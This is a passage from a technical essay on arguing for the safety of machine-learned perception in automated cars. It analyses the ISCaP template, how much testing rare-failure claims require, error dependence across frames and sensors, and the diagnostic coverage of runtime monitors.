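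The standards do not supply the argument either. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a risk limit for the vehicle into requirements for its components but is vague about how, and ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that these requirements already exist.

Salay and colleagues propose a template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). It starts with the probability of a crash caused by perception errors and splits it repeatedly, until engineers can measure or look up every remaining quantity. Each split follows from the rules of probability, so only the values of those final quantities depend on generalising from data.

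### From crashes down to single frames

ISCaP treats driving as a series of states, each a snapshot of the car and its surroundings, with one state per camera or lidar frame. The aim is to bound the probability that a randomly chosen state is a crash caused by perception errors.

The first split is by scenario. A hazardous misperception pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would make the car behave dangerously in it. For example, a car may be waiting to turn left while another vehicle approaches. The dangerous sequences are those in which the detector misses the other vehicle, or places it too far away, for long enough that the car starts to turn. Analysts take the scenarios from the hazard analysis of the whole car and define the patterns so that they do not overlap. The bounds then add up:

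P(crash) ≤ γ_res + γ₁ + γ₂ + …

Each numbered γ is an upper bound for one pattern, and γ_res covers the crashes that no pattern describes.

Splitting by scenario matters because the same error rate can do much more harm in one scenario than in another. In the model from *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a given probability of perception failure reduced safety more in free driving than at intersections when the car was moving fast, and more at intersections when it was moving slowly.

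The residual term is harder to estimate. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a US list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6 percent. But those crashes involved human drivers, and an automated car may crash in ways that people rarely do, such as by failing to detect an overturned lorry in daylight. The 0.6 percent is also a share of crashes, so it has to be multiplied by a crash rate before it can be added to the other terms.

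The second split divides the bound for each pattern into three factors:

γ = P(crash | scenario and errors) × P(errors | scenario) × P(scenario)

The first factor is the crash rate, the probability that the scenario ends in a crash if the dangerous errors occur. The second is the misperception rate, the probability that those errors occur in the scenario. The third is the exposure, how often the scenario comes up. Replacing the detector normally changes only the second factor, so a team that retrains its detector every few weeks can keep most of its safety argument.

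The third split is by perception-only conditions. These are circumstances, such as low sun or an oddly shaped vehicle, that affect how well the detector works but not what the car has to do:

P(errors | scenario) = Σ P(errors | scenario, condition) × P(condition | scenario)

Salay and colleagues suggest listing the conditions with a method such as CV-HAZOP, so the list of causes enters the calculation here. Rain complicates this because it makes objects harder to detect and the road slippery, so the car needs more room to stop when its detector is less reliable. ISCaP can handle this if analysts estimate how common rain is within the scenario, rather than in general.

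The last step leads from sequences of errors to errors in single frames. For each condition, a "linking expression" calculates the probability of a dangerous sequence from the error rate per frame. Engineers measure that rate on *N* test frames from the scenario and condition in question:

*m* = (number of frames with the dangerous error) / *N*

Salay and colleagues call this a risk-aware performance metric. Unlike the danger-weighted scores, it uses no hand-chosen weights. An error counts only if it belongs to a sequence that could cause a crash.

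### A stopped car ahead

The worked example uses PointPillars, the lidar detector from the nuScenes comparison, in an automated car that drives at up to 40 km/h in a small city in clear summer daylight. Another car is stopped in the lane ahead. If nothing goes wrong, the automated car brakes comfortably at about 2 m/s² and stops 4 metres behind it. Braking from 40 km/h takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames at ten frames a second.

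A crash can happen when the detector loses a stopped car and the automated car stops braking. Salay and colleagues used simple physics and simulation to find the shortest interruption in braking that could cause a crash. In the worst case, the automated car is just under 20 metres from the stopped one when it stops braking and accelerates as hard as it can. After 0.48 seconds, or five frames, even emergency braking cannot prevent the collision. The tracker keeps an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses.

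The pattern is therefore any approach with at least 14 misses, consecutive or not. If each frame has the same miss probability *p* and the frames are independent, the linking expression is the tail of a binomial distribution:

P(at least 14 misses in 55 frames) = Σ C(55, *l*) × *p*^*l* × (1 − *p*)^(55 − *l*), summed from *l* = 14 to 55

where C(55, *l*) is the number of ways to choose *l* frames out of 55.

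Salay and colleagues measured *p* on frames from KITTI in which a car was ahead. They separated out crowded scenes, those with more than ten objects within 40 metres, because they expected more misses there. To allow for sampling error, they used the upper end of a 99 percent confidence interval instead of the measured rate.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
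| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Bound on 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |

Weighting the two bounds by the last row gives

0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³ ≈ 9.98 × 10⁻⁵

or about one approach in 10,000. For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so a randomly chosen state ends such an approach with probability 1.11 / 500 ≈ 0.0022. They also assume that every dangerous pattern ends in a crash:

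1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 ≈ 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per state

The paper's calculation ends there. At ten states a second, the result corresponds to about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in roughly 126 hours of driving. This is an upper bound for one type of error in one scenario. The car may crash much less often in this scenario, but every other scenario adds risk.

The 2021 text appears to contain two misprints that matter when repeating the calculation. The formula for the metric counts the frames without the dangerous error, although the reported values are clearly miss rates. One version of the binomial sum starts at 1 instead of 14, which would give the probability of at least one miss, about 95 percent here.

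### Why the crowded scenes dominate

Crowded scenes make up about 4 percent of driving in this example but contribute 89 percent of the combined bound. Their contribution is high because only 67 frames were crowded, and the detector missed the car ahead in three of them. Salay and colleagues note that crowded scenes dominate, and recommend using such results to direct work on the detector to the conditions that contribute most to the risk. Doing so here would be a mistake, because the detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes than in ordinary ones.

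The paper does not include the following calculations. At the measured miss rates, the probability of 14 or more misses is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ in ordinary scenes and 1 × 10⁻⁷ in crowded ones, so crowded scenes would contribute less than 1 percent of the total. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the combined bound would have fallen to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a ninth of the published figure, with the same detector. The team needs more test frames of crowded scenes, and more training images of them might achieve nothing.

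The bound is also less safe than it looks, because Salay and colleagues calculate the confidence interval with a normal approximation. They consider it adequate for more than 30 frames, but it is poor with only three misses. The exact binomial method gives an upper bound of about 0.154 on the miss rate in crowded scenes, compared with their 0.110. The tail of the binomial distribution is very sensitive to *p*, so this difference raises the combined bound about sixteenfold, to 1.6 × 10⁻³.

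### Does the pattern always end in a crash?

Setting the crash rate to 1 is deliberately pessimistic. Two separate runs of nine misses satisfy the definition of the pattern but cause no crash, because the tracker bridges most of each run. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving with a different controller. The vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3 percent of the simulations ended in a collision. If a similar rate applied to the stopped car, the result would fall by a factor of nearly four.

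The same simulations also give reason to doubt the figure of 14 misses. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as newly detected and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. A tracker that needs several detections before it accepts a returning object would prolong an interruption similarly. If it needs three, and the simulation behind the figure of 14 did not allow for this, 11 misses could be enough. The bound for ordinary scenes would then rise from 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ to about 9 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 80 times higher. A small change to the tracker can therefore matter more than a large improvement in the detector, which is a good reason to consider the rest of the car when setting a detector's requirements.

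### Misses that come together

The assumption that misses are independent matters more than any of these corrections. PointPillars missed about 5 percent of the cars ahead, but, as with Detectors A and B, one cannot tell from this rate how the misses are spread. The risk-aware metric is the same for two different detectors with this rate. One misses any given car in about one frame in 20, because of random noise in the laser returns. The other detects 95 percent of cars in every frame and never detects the remaining 5 percent, perhaps because their paint reflects too little laser light.

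For the first detector, the binomial formula is correct, and 14 misses in one approach are extremely rare. For the second, the probability of 14 misses is simply the probability of meeting a car that it cannot see. With the upper bounds from the example, this is

0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 ≈ 0.07

which is about 700 times the published bound. Even this is not the worst case. Misses do the most damage if they come in bunches of exactly 14, because none are wasted. On average there are 55 × *p* misses per approach, so at most a share 55 × *p* / 14 of approaches can contain 14 or more. With the same upper bounds, this gives about 0.27.

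Only the second row of this table uses Salay and colleagues' result. The other rows and all the hourly figures are recalculated from their data.

| Assumption | Dangerous patterns per approach | Crashes per hour, if every pattern causes one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses, measured rates | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00005 |
| Independent misses, published bounds | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.008 |
| Independent misses, exact bound for crowded scenes | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 0.12 |
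| All frames of an approach fail together | 0.07 | 5.5 |
| Bunches of 14 misses | 0.27 | 22 |

The detector's results on the 1,546 frames are thus compatible with one crash in about 20,000 hours or with several an hour. The last two rows are not credible, since a few dozen approaches to stopped cars would expose a detector that bad. But much weaker dependence is enough to invalidate the published bound. If one car in 1,000 is invisible to the detector, the probability of the pattern is at least 0.001, ten times the bound. Those cars would add only 0.1 percentage points to the measured miss rate, far less than its margin of error.

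This is the clearest demonstration so far that an error rate means little unless we know what causes the errors. Measuring *m* more precisely cannot show whether a miss comes from something that changes between frames or something that stays the same throughout the approach, so this has to be established separately.

Salay and colleagues recognise the problem, and ISCaP allows a different linking expression for each perception-only condition. In their view, errors caused by rain or snow can be independent from frame to frame, while errors caused by the reflectance of a car's surface recur in every frame. They concede at the end of the paper that independence is a reasonable assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones. The template can therefore account for dependence between frames, but the worked example, whose number readers are most likely to remember, does not.

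There is some direct evidence that misses cluster. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) also tested PointPillars, on 1.4 hours of recordings from the Lyft dataset. It found three misses that could have led to a collision with severe or fatal injuries. They lasted 17 frames in total, an average of nearly six each. If misses were independent from one frame to the next, a detector that finds about 90 percent of objects, as this one did, would lose an object for an average of only 1.1 frames at a time. Three misses are a very small sample, and longer misses are more likely to count as severe, so the true difference may be smaller. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserted artificial perception errors into simulated driving and found that the persistence of errors significantly changes their effect on safety.

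### When separate frames make a car look worse

Oboril and colleagues, from Intel and the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a simpler link between perception errors and crashes:

crashes per hour = severe misses per hour × probability of a dangerous traffic situation

The second factor comes from drone recordings of German motorways. A situation is dangerous if the vehicle ahead is braking, or if the car would reach it within five seconds. This holds for 19.9 percent of driving time, weighted by speed range. The 17 missed frames in 1.4 hours are 12.1 an hour. (The paper prints "12.1 errors/second", but its result follows only from an hourly rate.) Multiplying the two factors gives a predicted severe crash about every 25 minutes. Human drivers on German motorways cause about one every 130,000 hours.

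The team presents this as an illustration, with an academic detector and a single sensor. They also assume the worst case for each miss, in which the missed vehicle is standing still and the car is driving at the speed limit. But much of the result comes from treating every frame as a new situation, so that a miss lasting six frames counts as six chances of a crash. If each of the three misses counted once, the model would predict a crash every 2.3 hours instead.

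Ignoring the connection between frames can therefore make the risk look too high or too low. In Oboril and colleagues' model, a single missed frame in a dangerous situation is enough for a crash, so counting a long miss frame by frame overstates the risk. A crash in ISCaP's example takes 14 misses, and treating them as independent greatly understates the risk. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for duration and leave this to future work.

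### A later use of ISCaP

Published applications of ISCaP seem to be scarce. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied it to the same stopped car with a camera detector, YOLOv5, and the BDD100k driving dataset. Their contribution concerns the perception-only conditions. Instead of asking experts for a list, they trained a classifier on the weather, the type of road, the time of day and image properties such as contrast, and it sorted the images into ten groups. In two groups, the detector was unreliable. One consisted of dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the ODD and calculated the bound for the other eight:

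1 × 0.232 × 0.0022 ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per state

At ten states a second, that is 18 crashes an hour. The paper does not compare the result with an acceptance criterion but leaves that judgement to a safety expert.

According to the case description, a crash takes nine misses to defeat the tracker and five more to cause the collision. Although the template is formally correct, the calculation seems to skip a step by multiplying the single-frame miss rate directly, as if one miss were enough. With a miss rate of 0.232 and independent frames, about 40 percent of 55-frame approaches would contain at least 14 misses, so 0.232 is too low to be an upper bound on the probability of this pattern.

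### Counting approaches instead of frames

A year before ISCaP, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, had shown how to avoid the independence assumption. Their car drives along a straight road at constant speed and brakes fully as soon as it estimates that an obstacle is closer than a set distance. It gets *k* distance estimates in time to stop, and it hits the obstacle only if all of them are too high. The probability of this cannot exceed the probability that any one of them is too high, however the errors depend on each other:

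P(collision) ≤ the lowest error probability among the *k* estimates

If the car meets less than one obstacle per 100 kilometres, and its last estimate before it must brake is too high less than once in 1,000 approaches, it will have fewer than 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per kilometre. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also track confidence, which ISCaP leaves largely to future work. If each of the two figures has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion holds with at least 90 percent confidence.

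They assume that errors are independent only when arguing that a car is unsafe. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so independence is about the best that a manufacturer can hope for, and a car that fails the target even on that assumption is not safe enough. With ten estimates that are each wrong once in 1,000 times, the probability of a collision ranges from 10⁻³⁰ if the errors are independent to 10⁻³ if they always occur together.

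This approach is more trustworthy than the binomial formula, but it requires a very low miss rate. To guarantee the published ISCaP bound of about 10⁻⁴ per approach for any kind of dependence, the miss rate per frame would have to be below 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. PointPillars' miss rate was 2,000 times that. Salay and colleagues point out that the example is idealised and leaves out environmental conditions. It also has no tracker and assumes that unnecessary braking does no harm.

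A more practical solution is to count encounters instead of frames. In the framework that Werling and colleagues describe for BMW, a sensor fails an encounter if it does not detect the object early enough for the car to stop. The misses within an encounter need not be independent, because each encounter counts once. If a sensor fails in *f* of *n* encounters, they estimate its failure probability as (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2), so a sensor that has never failed still gets a probability above zero.

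In their example, with invented numbers, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. The car brakes if at least two sensors report a person. If the sensors fail independently, the car fails to brake with a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. This is far lower than testing the whole car in 1,000 encounters could demonstrate.

But this calculation still assumes independence, now between sensors instead of between frames. If something caused two sensors to miss an object at the same time in one encounter in 10,000, that alone would be nine times the calculated probability. As an example of such a cause, Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty telling a stationary object from the background, so both are more likely to miss a stopped car. The BMW framework therefore estimates each sensor's performance separately for stationary objects and uses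 a Bayesian network to represent the causes that sensors share.

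## How much testing does a very low failure rate need?

Every argument from a detector's misses to a crash rate starts with a failure rate that somebody measured on a sample. An acceptance criterion limits the failure rate on the road, which can be quite different. The contract that Burton sets for a learned component requires the guarantees *G* to hold, whenever the assumptions *A* do, with a probability of at least *AC*. Written out, with P(*i*) for how often input *i* occurs in the ODD, the condition is

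(Σ P(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A* and *G*) / (Σ P(*i*) over inputs that satisfy *A*) ≥ *AC*

Since nobody knows P for a public road, engineers can only count failures among the inputs they tested:

λ = (tested inputs that satisfy *A* but violate *G*) / (tested inputs that satisfy *A*)

They then check whether 1 − λ is greater than *AC*. The count weights every tested input equally, so it matches the acceptance criterion only if each kind of input is as common in the test set as it is on the road.

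### A test set with too little fog

Suppose a detector misses 20 percent of pedestrians in fog and 1 percent elsewhere, and fog is rarer in the test set than on the road:

| | Share of fog | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | 1% | 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.19% |
| Operation | 5% | 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95% |

If the acceptance criterion allows a failure rate of 1.5 percent, this detector meets it in the test but not on the road. A larger test set with the same share of fog would make the engineers more confident in the wrong failure rate. With a million independent samples, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1.17 to 1.21 percent.

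Measuring the miss rate in fog separately and giving it a weight of 5 percent can correct the error. But the testers first have to suspect that fog matters and find out how common it is, and the test has to include enough pedestrians in fog. If only 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians are in fog and the detector misses 20 of them, the miss rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 29 percent, so the overall miss rate in operation could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.4 percent.

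Burton wants test inputs to be representative and also capable of exposing failures. These aims conflict if engineers only count failures. A test set that is half fog would expose many more misses, but its miss rate of 10.5 percent would not be representative. Engineers can meet both aims by weighting each condition's miss rate by how often that condition occurs in use, at least for the conditions they have identified.

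### Three divided by the number of trials

Even a perfectly representative test provides only limited evidence about rare failures. Suppose a system completes *n* independent trials without failing, and each trial fails with probability *p*. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95 percent confidence, engineers rule out every value of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

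(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, this gives

*p* ≤ 3 / *n*

A thousand trials without a failure thus support a failure rate of at most 0.3 percent. A target of one failure in a billion trials requires three billion trials with no failures, or 4.7 billion with one failure.

The time needed for three billion trials depends on what counts as a trial. If the target applies to each hour of driving, one car would need about 342,000 years. If it applies to each camera frame, a car that records ten frames a second would need only nine and a half years, but this figure is misleading because neighbouring frames are not independent.

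### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, applied this formula to whole vehicles. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than this, a manufacturer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

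This is the most favourable case, because it assumes nobody dies during the test. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20 percent, the manufacturer would have to observe about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths. At human drivers' fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate before release that the vehicles are safe with respect to deaths and injuries.

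The number of miles needed depends on the kind of harm and the required confidence. Reported crashes are much more common than deaths, at 190 per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. At 50 percent confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the 275 million miles needed for deaths fall to 64 million. A fleet of ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about six weeks at the same pace, but it would expose the public to the risk that the test is meant to measure.

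### What prior confidence is worth

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before test driving begins. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. When failures are very rare, however, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few engineers could justify a complete prior distribution.

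Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask for less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal ε. A method called conservative Bayesian inference then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least favourable answer. After *n* miles without failure, the confidence that the true rate is below a required limit *p* is at least

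θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The following table applies the formula to the human fatality rate, with an engineering goal 100 times lower.

| Prior confidence θ | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior confidence cuts RAND's mileage by three quarters, which is why *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adopts the method. But an assessor who is already 95 percent sure needs no test miles at all, so the argument now depends mostly on the evidence for θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ partly on simple safety subsystems that stop the car, which may not need machine learning and so could be verified by conventional methods. That seems sensible for the stopping mechanism, but the subsystem also has to recognise when to stop, and this often depends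 on perception.

A failure also greatly increases the distance the method requires. If θ is 90 percent and the assessor assumes, as in an example from the paper, that no car can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. With one death, the least favourable prior divides the possibilities between a nearly perfect car and a car just over the limit, and the death is strong evidence for the latter. Few people would hold exactly this prior, so the figure is a worst case, but an assessor who wants a claim that is conservative for every compatible prior has to accept it.

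### Trials that fail together

Like RAND, Zhao and colleagues assume that each mile is independent of the others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to doubt this. Inputs that make software fail tend to lie close together, so a car that enters such conditions stays in them for a while. A first failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely.

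Their model has two unknowns, the probability *X* that a trial fails and the probability Λ that a trial fails if the previous one did. A short calculation with this model shows what dependence does to the 3/*n* rule. The chance of *n* clean trials is roughly e^(−*nX*(1 − Λ)), so the bound becomes

*X* ≤ 3 / (*n* × (1 − Λ))

The average run of failures lasts 1 / (1 − Λ) trials. If a detector's misses last six frames on average, as in the recordings that Oboril and colleagues analysed, a test with no failures supports an upper bound of 18/*n* on the failure rate rather than 3/*n*. As Λ approaches 1, even a very long record without failures provides almost no evidence of a low failure rate.

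Because an assessor does not know Λ, some results are strange. Salako and Zhao found scenarios in which a system with no failures deserves less confidence than one with a few, probably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering, which a clean record cannot provide. They also found that unless an assessor has enough confidence before testing begins, a growing number of successes will eventually lower it. In other scenarios, assuming independence does no harm. All these results concern the least confidence that an assessor can justify, so they do not show how strongly failures cluster in real cars.

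### Burton's four kinds of evidence

Burton's alternative to more testing is to combine different kinds of evidence:

- Direct measurement estimates the failure rate of the whole machine-learning system, including any processing after the model, on a set of test inputs.
- Evaluation of insufficiencies examines properties of the model itself, such as how its errors are distributed, which conditions trigger them and how it reacts to small changes in the input.
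- Operation-time measures contribute their diagnostic coverage, the share of the model's remaining errors that they detect.
- Design-time measures include choosing better training data, changing the model or restricting the ODD.

Engineers set a validation target *VT* for each measured property *E* and a required coverage *DC* for each operation-time measure *OT*. If the system meets them all, they infer that it also meets its acceptance criterion:

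(*E*₁ ≥ *VT*₁ and *OT*₁ ≥ *DC*₁) and … and (*E*ₙ ≥ *VT*ₙ and *OT*ₙ ≥ *DC*ₙ) ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ *AC*

The subscript "ind" marks an inductive step, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion more credible but does not prove it. Burton calls the remaining gap a "leap of faith". The formula omits design-time measures because the other kinds of evidence have to show whether those measures worked.

The size of the leap varies greatly with the kind of evidence. If a model misses 1 percent of pedestrians and a radar check catches 90 percent of those misses, 0.1 percent remain, provided that the engineers measured both figures under the conditions of use. If the evidence is that the model tolerates a certain amount of image noise, there is no such calculation, and someone has to show how noise tolerance relates to missed pedestrians. Burton offers no rule for setting the validation targets or for deciding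 how strongly several pieces of evidence together support the conclusion. For example, two measurements on the same images would both be wrong about fog if the images did not represent it. The formula is a useful list of what an argument must contain, but it does not provide a way to calculate a failure rate.

### Calculating the risk of a blocked lane

Werling and colleagues do calculate such a rate. They call the attempt to prove safety by building a car and then driving it the "approval trap", and they estimate risk separately for each hazardous scenario:

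injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

In their main example, another vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane. This happens once in 50 hours. If the car does not react, it always collides, and one collision in ten is fatal. The team allows this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, so the car may fail to react with a probability of at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

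They estimate the failure rate as (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2) after *f* failures in *n* encounters. By this estimate, testing the complete car would take two million encounters without failure, or 100 million hours of driving at one encounter every 50 hours. Even this is optimistic, because the formula gives an average of the plausible failure rates, and the 95 percent upper bound is three times as high.

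Using three sensors with a two-out-of-three vote greatly reduces the testing needed. If the sensors fail independently, about 2,450 encounters without any sensor failing would be enough, since 3 × (1/2,452)² is about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The next step in the framework is to examine what affects each sensor. Engineers stage the scenario on a test track and vary factors such as speed, rain and the angle of the stopped vehicle. In a simulated comparison of test designs, changing one factor at a time over 100 runs did not reveal the angle's effect. Testing all 16 combinations of four factors revealed it in 96 runs, along with an interaction between angle and speed.

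Data from customers' cars show how often each combination of factors occurs in traffic. This deals with the fog problem because the calculation weights sensor performance by road conditions instead of test-track conditions. A Bayesian network joins the factors, the sensor errors, the braking and the injuries, and a computer draws random encounters from it. In the example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a probability of severe or fatal injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of driving. Human drivers in the example cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ such injuries per hour across all scenarios. The engineers therefore limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

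Werling and colleagues chose these numbers for clarity rather than realism, so the numbers illustrate the method but are not evidence that BMW's car is safe. The method is the most complete answer so far to how to combine evidence. Its weak point is still the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose a shared cause disables two sensors in one encounter in 1,000. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 37 percent chance of missing it, yet this cause alone would make the failure rate 2,000 times the target. Ruling out a shared cause at the target rate by testing would take about six million encounters, as many as showing at 95 percent confidence that the complete car meets the target.

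Redundancy therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers have other reasons to believe that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues base this belief on the sensors' different physical principles and independent training data. A shared cause missing from the Bayesian network does not affect the calculated result. The simulation's margin of error, ±1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, does not account for missing causes either, because it reflects only the number of random draws.

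### Bounds from learning theory

Statistical learning theory offers another route, a generalisation bound, which limits a model's true error rate by using its error on the training data. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose putting such bounds into the hazard analysis of the whole system. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model *h* in a class *H* satisfies

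true error(*h*) ≤ training error(*h*) + *f*(*H*, *D*, δ)

where *D* is the training set. The last term is a penalty for the freedom that training had to choose a model that happens to fit the data.

For neural networks this penalty is usually far too large to give a useful bound. In the simplest bound it is √((ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*), where |*H*| is the number of possible models and *m* the number of training examples. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With a million training images, the penalty is about 3.3, or 330 percent, so the bound is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent.

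PAC-Bayes bounds are much tighter. They apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution *Q*, and the penalty depends on how far *Q* departs from a prior *P* that does not depend on the data used for the guarantee. One standard version is

*D*_KL(training error ‖ true error) ≤ [*D*_KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) + ln(2√*m* / δ)] / *m*

These bounds are still significantly weaker than an ordinary test on held-out data, according to *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025). Researchers often tighten them by using part of the data to choose the prior *P*. On harder tasks, such as recognising objects in small photographs, this amounts to a more mathematically complicated way of holding back a test set. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that, for a wide range of these bounds, the guarantee depends only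 on how training errors are distributed under the prior, not on anything that explains why the network generalises.

Better bounds of this kind would not reach one in a billion either. Even if the training error is zero and *Q* equals *P*, so that the penalty for fitting the data vanishes, the bound from a million examples is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ at 95 percent confidence. A million failure-free test trials give a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ at the same confidence.

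Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that the bounds they considered were wrong by orders of magnitude. They also point out that adding rare, difficult cases to the training set, which is good engineering practice, can break the bounds' assumption that training and operational data follow the same distribution.

Aviation regulators face the same limit. The European regulator EASA asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds in its objective LM-04, but acknowledges in its guidance that they are typically too loose for large networks, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes. That paper avoids the bounds by comparing a network with existing lookup tables at every point of a discretised input space and storing each deviation, so no point is left untested. This works when the input is a few numbers, but not for a camera, because even a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10²⁴¹ possible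 values.

### A new version on a changing road

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires the road tests behind a reliability claim to use the same software version that the claim covers. A team that retrains its detector every four weeks would therefore have to start counting miles again after each retraining. In four weeks, RAND's fleet of 100 cars covers about 1.7 million miles. If no one is killed over that distance, the test supports an upper limit of 178 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 160 times the rate for human drivers.

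Some evidence gathered before an update can still count afterwards. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to the failure rates before and after a change, and let the assessor state what is known about how the two are related. A claim that the new version is no worse would let the assessor reuse much of the old record, but it needs justification. Retraining might halve the miss rate in ordinary weather, from 1 to 0.5 percent, and double it in fog, from 20 to 40 percent. With fog in 5 percent of operation, the overall miss rate would rise from 1.95 to 2.48 percent, but on a test set with 1 percent fog it would fall from 1.19 to about 0.9 percent.

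Werling and colleagues record the raw sensor data from their track experiments so they can run each new software version on the same encounters without staging them again. This is probably the most practical way to keep evidence up to date. However, developers who see the results repeatedly may start to fit the software to these recordings, so the team recommends restricting developers' access to the validation data. New sensors also require new recordings, because data from older cars can show how often a scenario occurs but not how well the new sensors will perform in it.

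The failure rate can change even if the software does not. If fog became twice as common on the car's routes, the original detector's miss rate would rise from 1.95 to 2.9 percent. Because automated cars might also change the traffic around them, Werling and colleagues monitor cars in service. They look for signs of trouble that are more frequent than deaths, which are too rare to give a timely warning. In one example, a team analyses every emergency manoeuvre in which a car stops by itself, and switches the system off on stretches of road where these manoeuvres cluster. A car does not make an emergency stop for a pedestrian it never detects, so this monitoring can overlook the most dangerous misses.

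## Can the remaining errors be caught while the system runs?

A runtime monitor works inside the car, where it can react to an error before anyone is hurt. It checks the perception component during operation and triggers a response, such as slowing down, when it finds signs of an error. Its contribution to a safety argument depends on its diagnostic coverage (*DC*), the share of hazardous errors that it detects. If the detector makes hazardous errors at a rate *e*, the rate that remains is

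*e* × (1 − *DC*)

A radar check with 90 percent coverage thus cuts a miss rate of 1 percent to 0.1 percent.

The alarm also has to come in time. If the car has to start braking by frame 17 to avoid a pedestrian, an alarm in frame 20 should not count towards coverage.

### When the monitor fails with the detector

The multiplication is only correct if the 90 percent applies to the errors that the detector makes on the road. Suppose fog accounts for 5 percent of driving but half of the detector's misses, and the monitor uses the same camera:

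| | Miss rate, as a share of all cases | Coverage | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.5% | 90% | 0.05% |
| Fog | 0.5% | 10% | 0.45% |
| Total | 1.0% | 50% | 0.50% |

The remaining error rate is five times the 0.1 percent the engineers expected. A test set with too little fog hides the problem. With fog in 1 percent of the images, the measured coverage is about 77 percent. A second monitor helps little if it depends on the same camera and also fails in fog.

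### Four signs of an error

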